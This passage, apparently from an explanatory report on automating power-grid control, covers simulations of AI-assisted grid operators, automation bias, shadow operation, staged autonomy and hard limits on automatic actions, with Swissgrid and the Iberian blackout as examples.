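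Tapia and colleagues gave AI to between one and twelve players of each type and ran every case 50 times, with 1,000 rounds in each run. When few players had AI, total welfare rose and stayed high. As more players had it, more runs fell into a much worse state and remained there. The players without AI seemed to stabilise the system because their mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

The formula helps explain this result. Suppose *T* is 1 and a player has one good option with a payoff of 3 and one poor option with a payoff of 1. The player picks the poor option about 12% of the time. With ten such poor options, the player picks one of them about 58% of the time. A wider choice therefore produces more mistakes, some of them large. A real optimiser that always selects the best option it finds would not make this kind of mistake, though it could make others.

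When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI players to levels close to their present one, the drift disappeared, but welfare settled about 60 times further below the best value than in the runs with only one or three AI players of each type. This shortfall was still only about a fifth of that in the bad state. Giving the AI players faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best option did not cause the drift.

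The evidence is too weak to predict how a real grid would behave. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. Their own model omits line overloads and cascading failures. A popular summary by RAND attributes the decline partly to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the others' moves, but the model does not simulate operators' understanding. The simulations are still a reason to test how several automated systems behave together, even if each works well alone.

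### Supporting the operator

An independent check reduces the number of errors that reach the operator. If a power-flow check catches 80% of the 100 errors in the earlier example, 20 remain, and an operator who catches 90% of those acts on only two. But if operators pay less attention because they know about the check, and their detection rate falls to 50%, they act on 10, as many as without the check. A TSO should therefore measure operators' detection rate with the check in place, rather than assume it stays the same. There is still a strong case for such checks because fatigue does not affect them, although they cannot catch errors in data they share with the tool.

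Some evidence from aviation supports training operators. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, reviews flight-simulator studies in which people did better after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to verify the system. Making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy also reduced the bias. Crews were as prone to it as individuals, so a second operator may not help much if both look at the same recommendation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also reports that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. This evidence doesn't show how long the effect lasts in a control room where the tool is right for months at a time.

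Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, suggest designing the software to discourage operators from agreeing too easily. One proposal is to present defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a conclusion. For example, a switching tool could display a warning that a plan depends on a three-hour-old wind forecast. The proposal is philosophical and has not been tested in a control room, and operators may learn to click past such messages if they appear too often.

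Regular practice without the tool is the most direct response to lost skills. Evidence is lacking on how much practice grid operators need, but a TSO can collect its own by measuring each operator's speed and accuracy in a simulator with the tool off. If results decline from one session to the next, the sessions are too far apart.

### Earning the right to act

In shadow operation, the tool runs on live data and records its recommendations, but nobody acts on them. Engineers then compare the recommendations with what the operators did and what happened on the grid. This tests the tool against missing readings, wrong line statuses and other faults that a simulator may leave out.

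A month of shadow operation with one decision every 15 minutes produces about 2,900 decisions, but those made on the same day often share a forecast error. If each day counts as one trial and none goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one bad day in ten. A summer month is also weak evidence of how the tool would perform in winter.

In shadow operation, engineers cannot observe what would have happened if the operators had followed the tool, so they have to simulate it. They also learn nothing about automation bias, because the operators do not see the recommendations. The Optimizer's time as a little-used advisory tool could have provided evidence similar to that from shadow operation, but Swissgrid has not published a comparison between the tool's advice and the operators' decisions.

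After that, a TSO could increase the tool's autonomy in stages, letting it first recommend, then act unless an operator objects within a few minutes, and finally act alone on a limited range of tasks. Swissgrid moved from advice to automatic action and now plans to extend the Optimizer to further steps in the control-energy process. In its published account, Swissgrid attributes the move to the project's momentum and the aim of raising usage, and gives no error rate that the tool had to reach first.

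One apparently successful deployment is limited evidence for staged autonomy. The approach is more convincing if the TSO decides in advance when the tool should move to the next stage and when it should go back to an earlier one. For example, the TSO could return the tool to advisory use after two wrong activations above 50 MW in a month. Without such a rule, staff may keep an unreliable tool on autopilot because nobody wants to take over its work.

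### Automatic action within hard limits

Hard limits restrict how much damage an automatic system can do before somebody notices. Suppose a separate program allows an autopilot to activate at most 100 MW every 15 minutes, and the TSO has 400 MW of automatic reserve to correct mistakes. If every activation is wrong in the same direction, four activations use up the reserve in about an hour. In general, the largest permitted error multiplied by the number of actions before someone intervenes has to stay below the available reserve. The limit has to be in a program that the autopilot cannot change, and operators need an alarm well before the fourth wrong activation.

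This approach has the longest record, since protection equipment has disconnected overloaded lines without human approval for decades. RAND's restricted simulations also favour a narrow range of action, though only weakly. The Iberian blackout is good evidence that some actions have to be automatic, but it also shows the danger of badly chosen limits. Power Magazine reports that protection at some Spanish power stations tripped at a lower voltage than the rules permitted, and sometimes without the delay that would have let a short peak pass. These automatic disconnections drove the cascade. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed mainly for low frequency and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

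Human approval is still useful here if it comes earlier. Without time pressure, engineers can choose the voltage at which a reactor should connect, simulate the consequences and have a colleague check the setting. The controller can then act within seconds. Someone also has to inspect the settings on the equipment periodically, because the rules for Spanish power stations did not ensure that the stations' protection complied.
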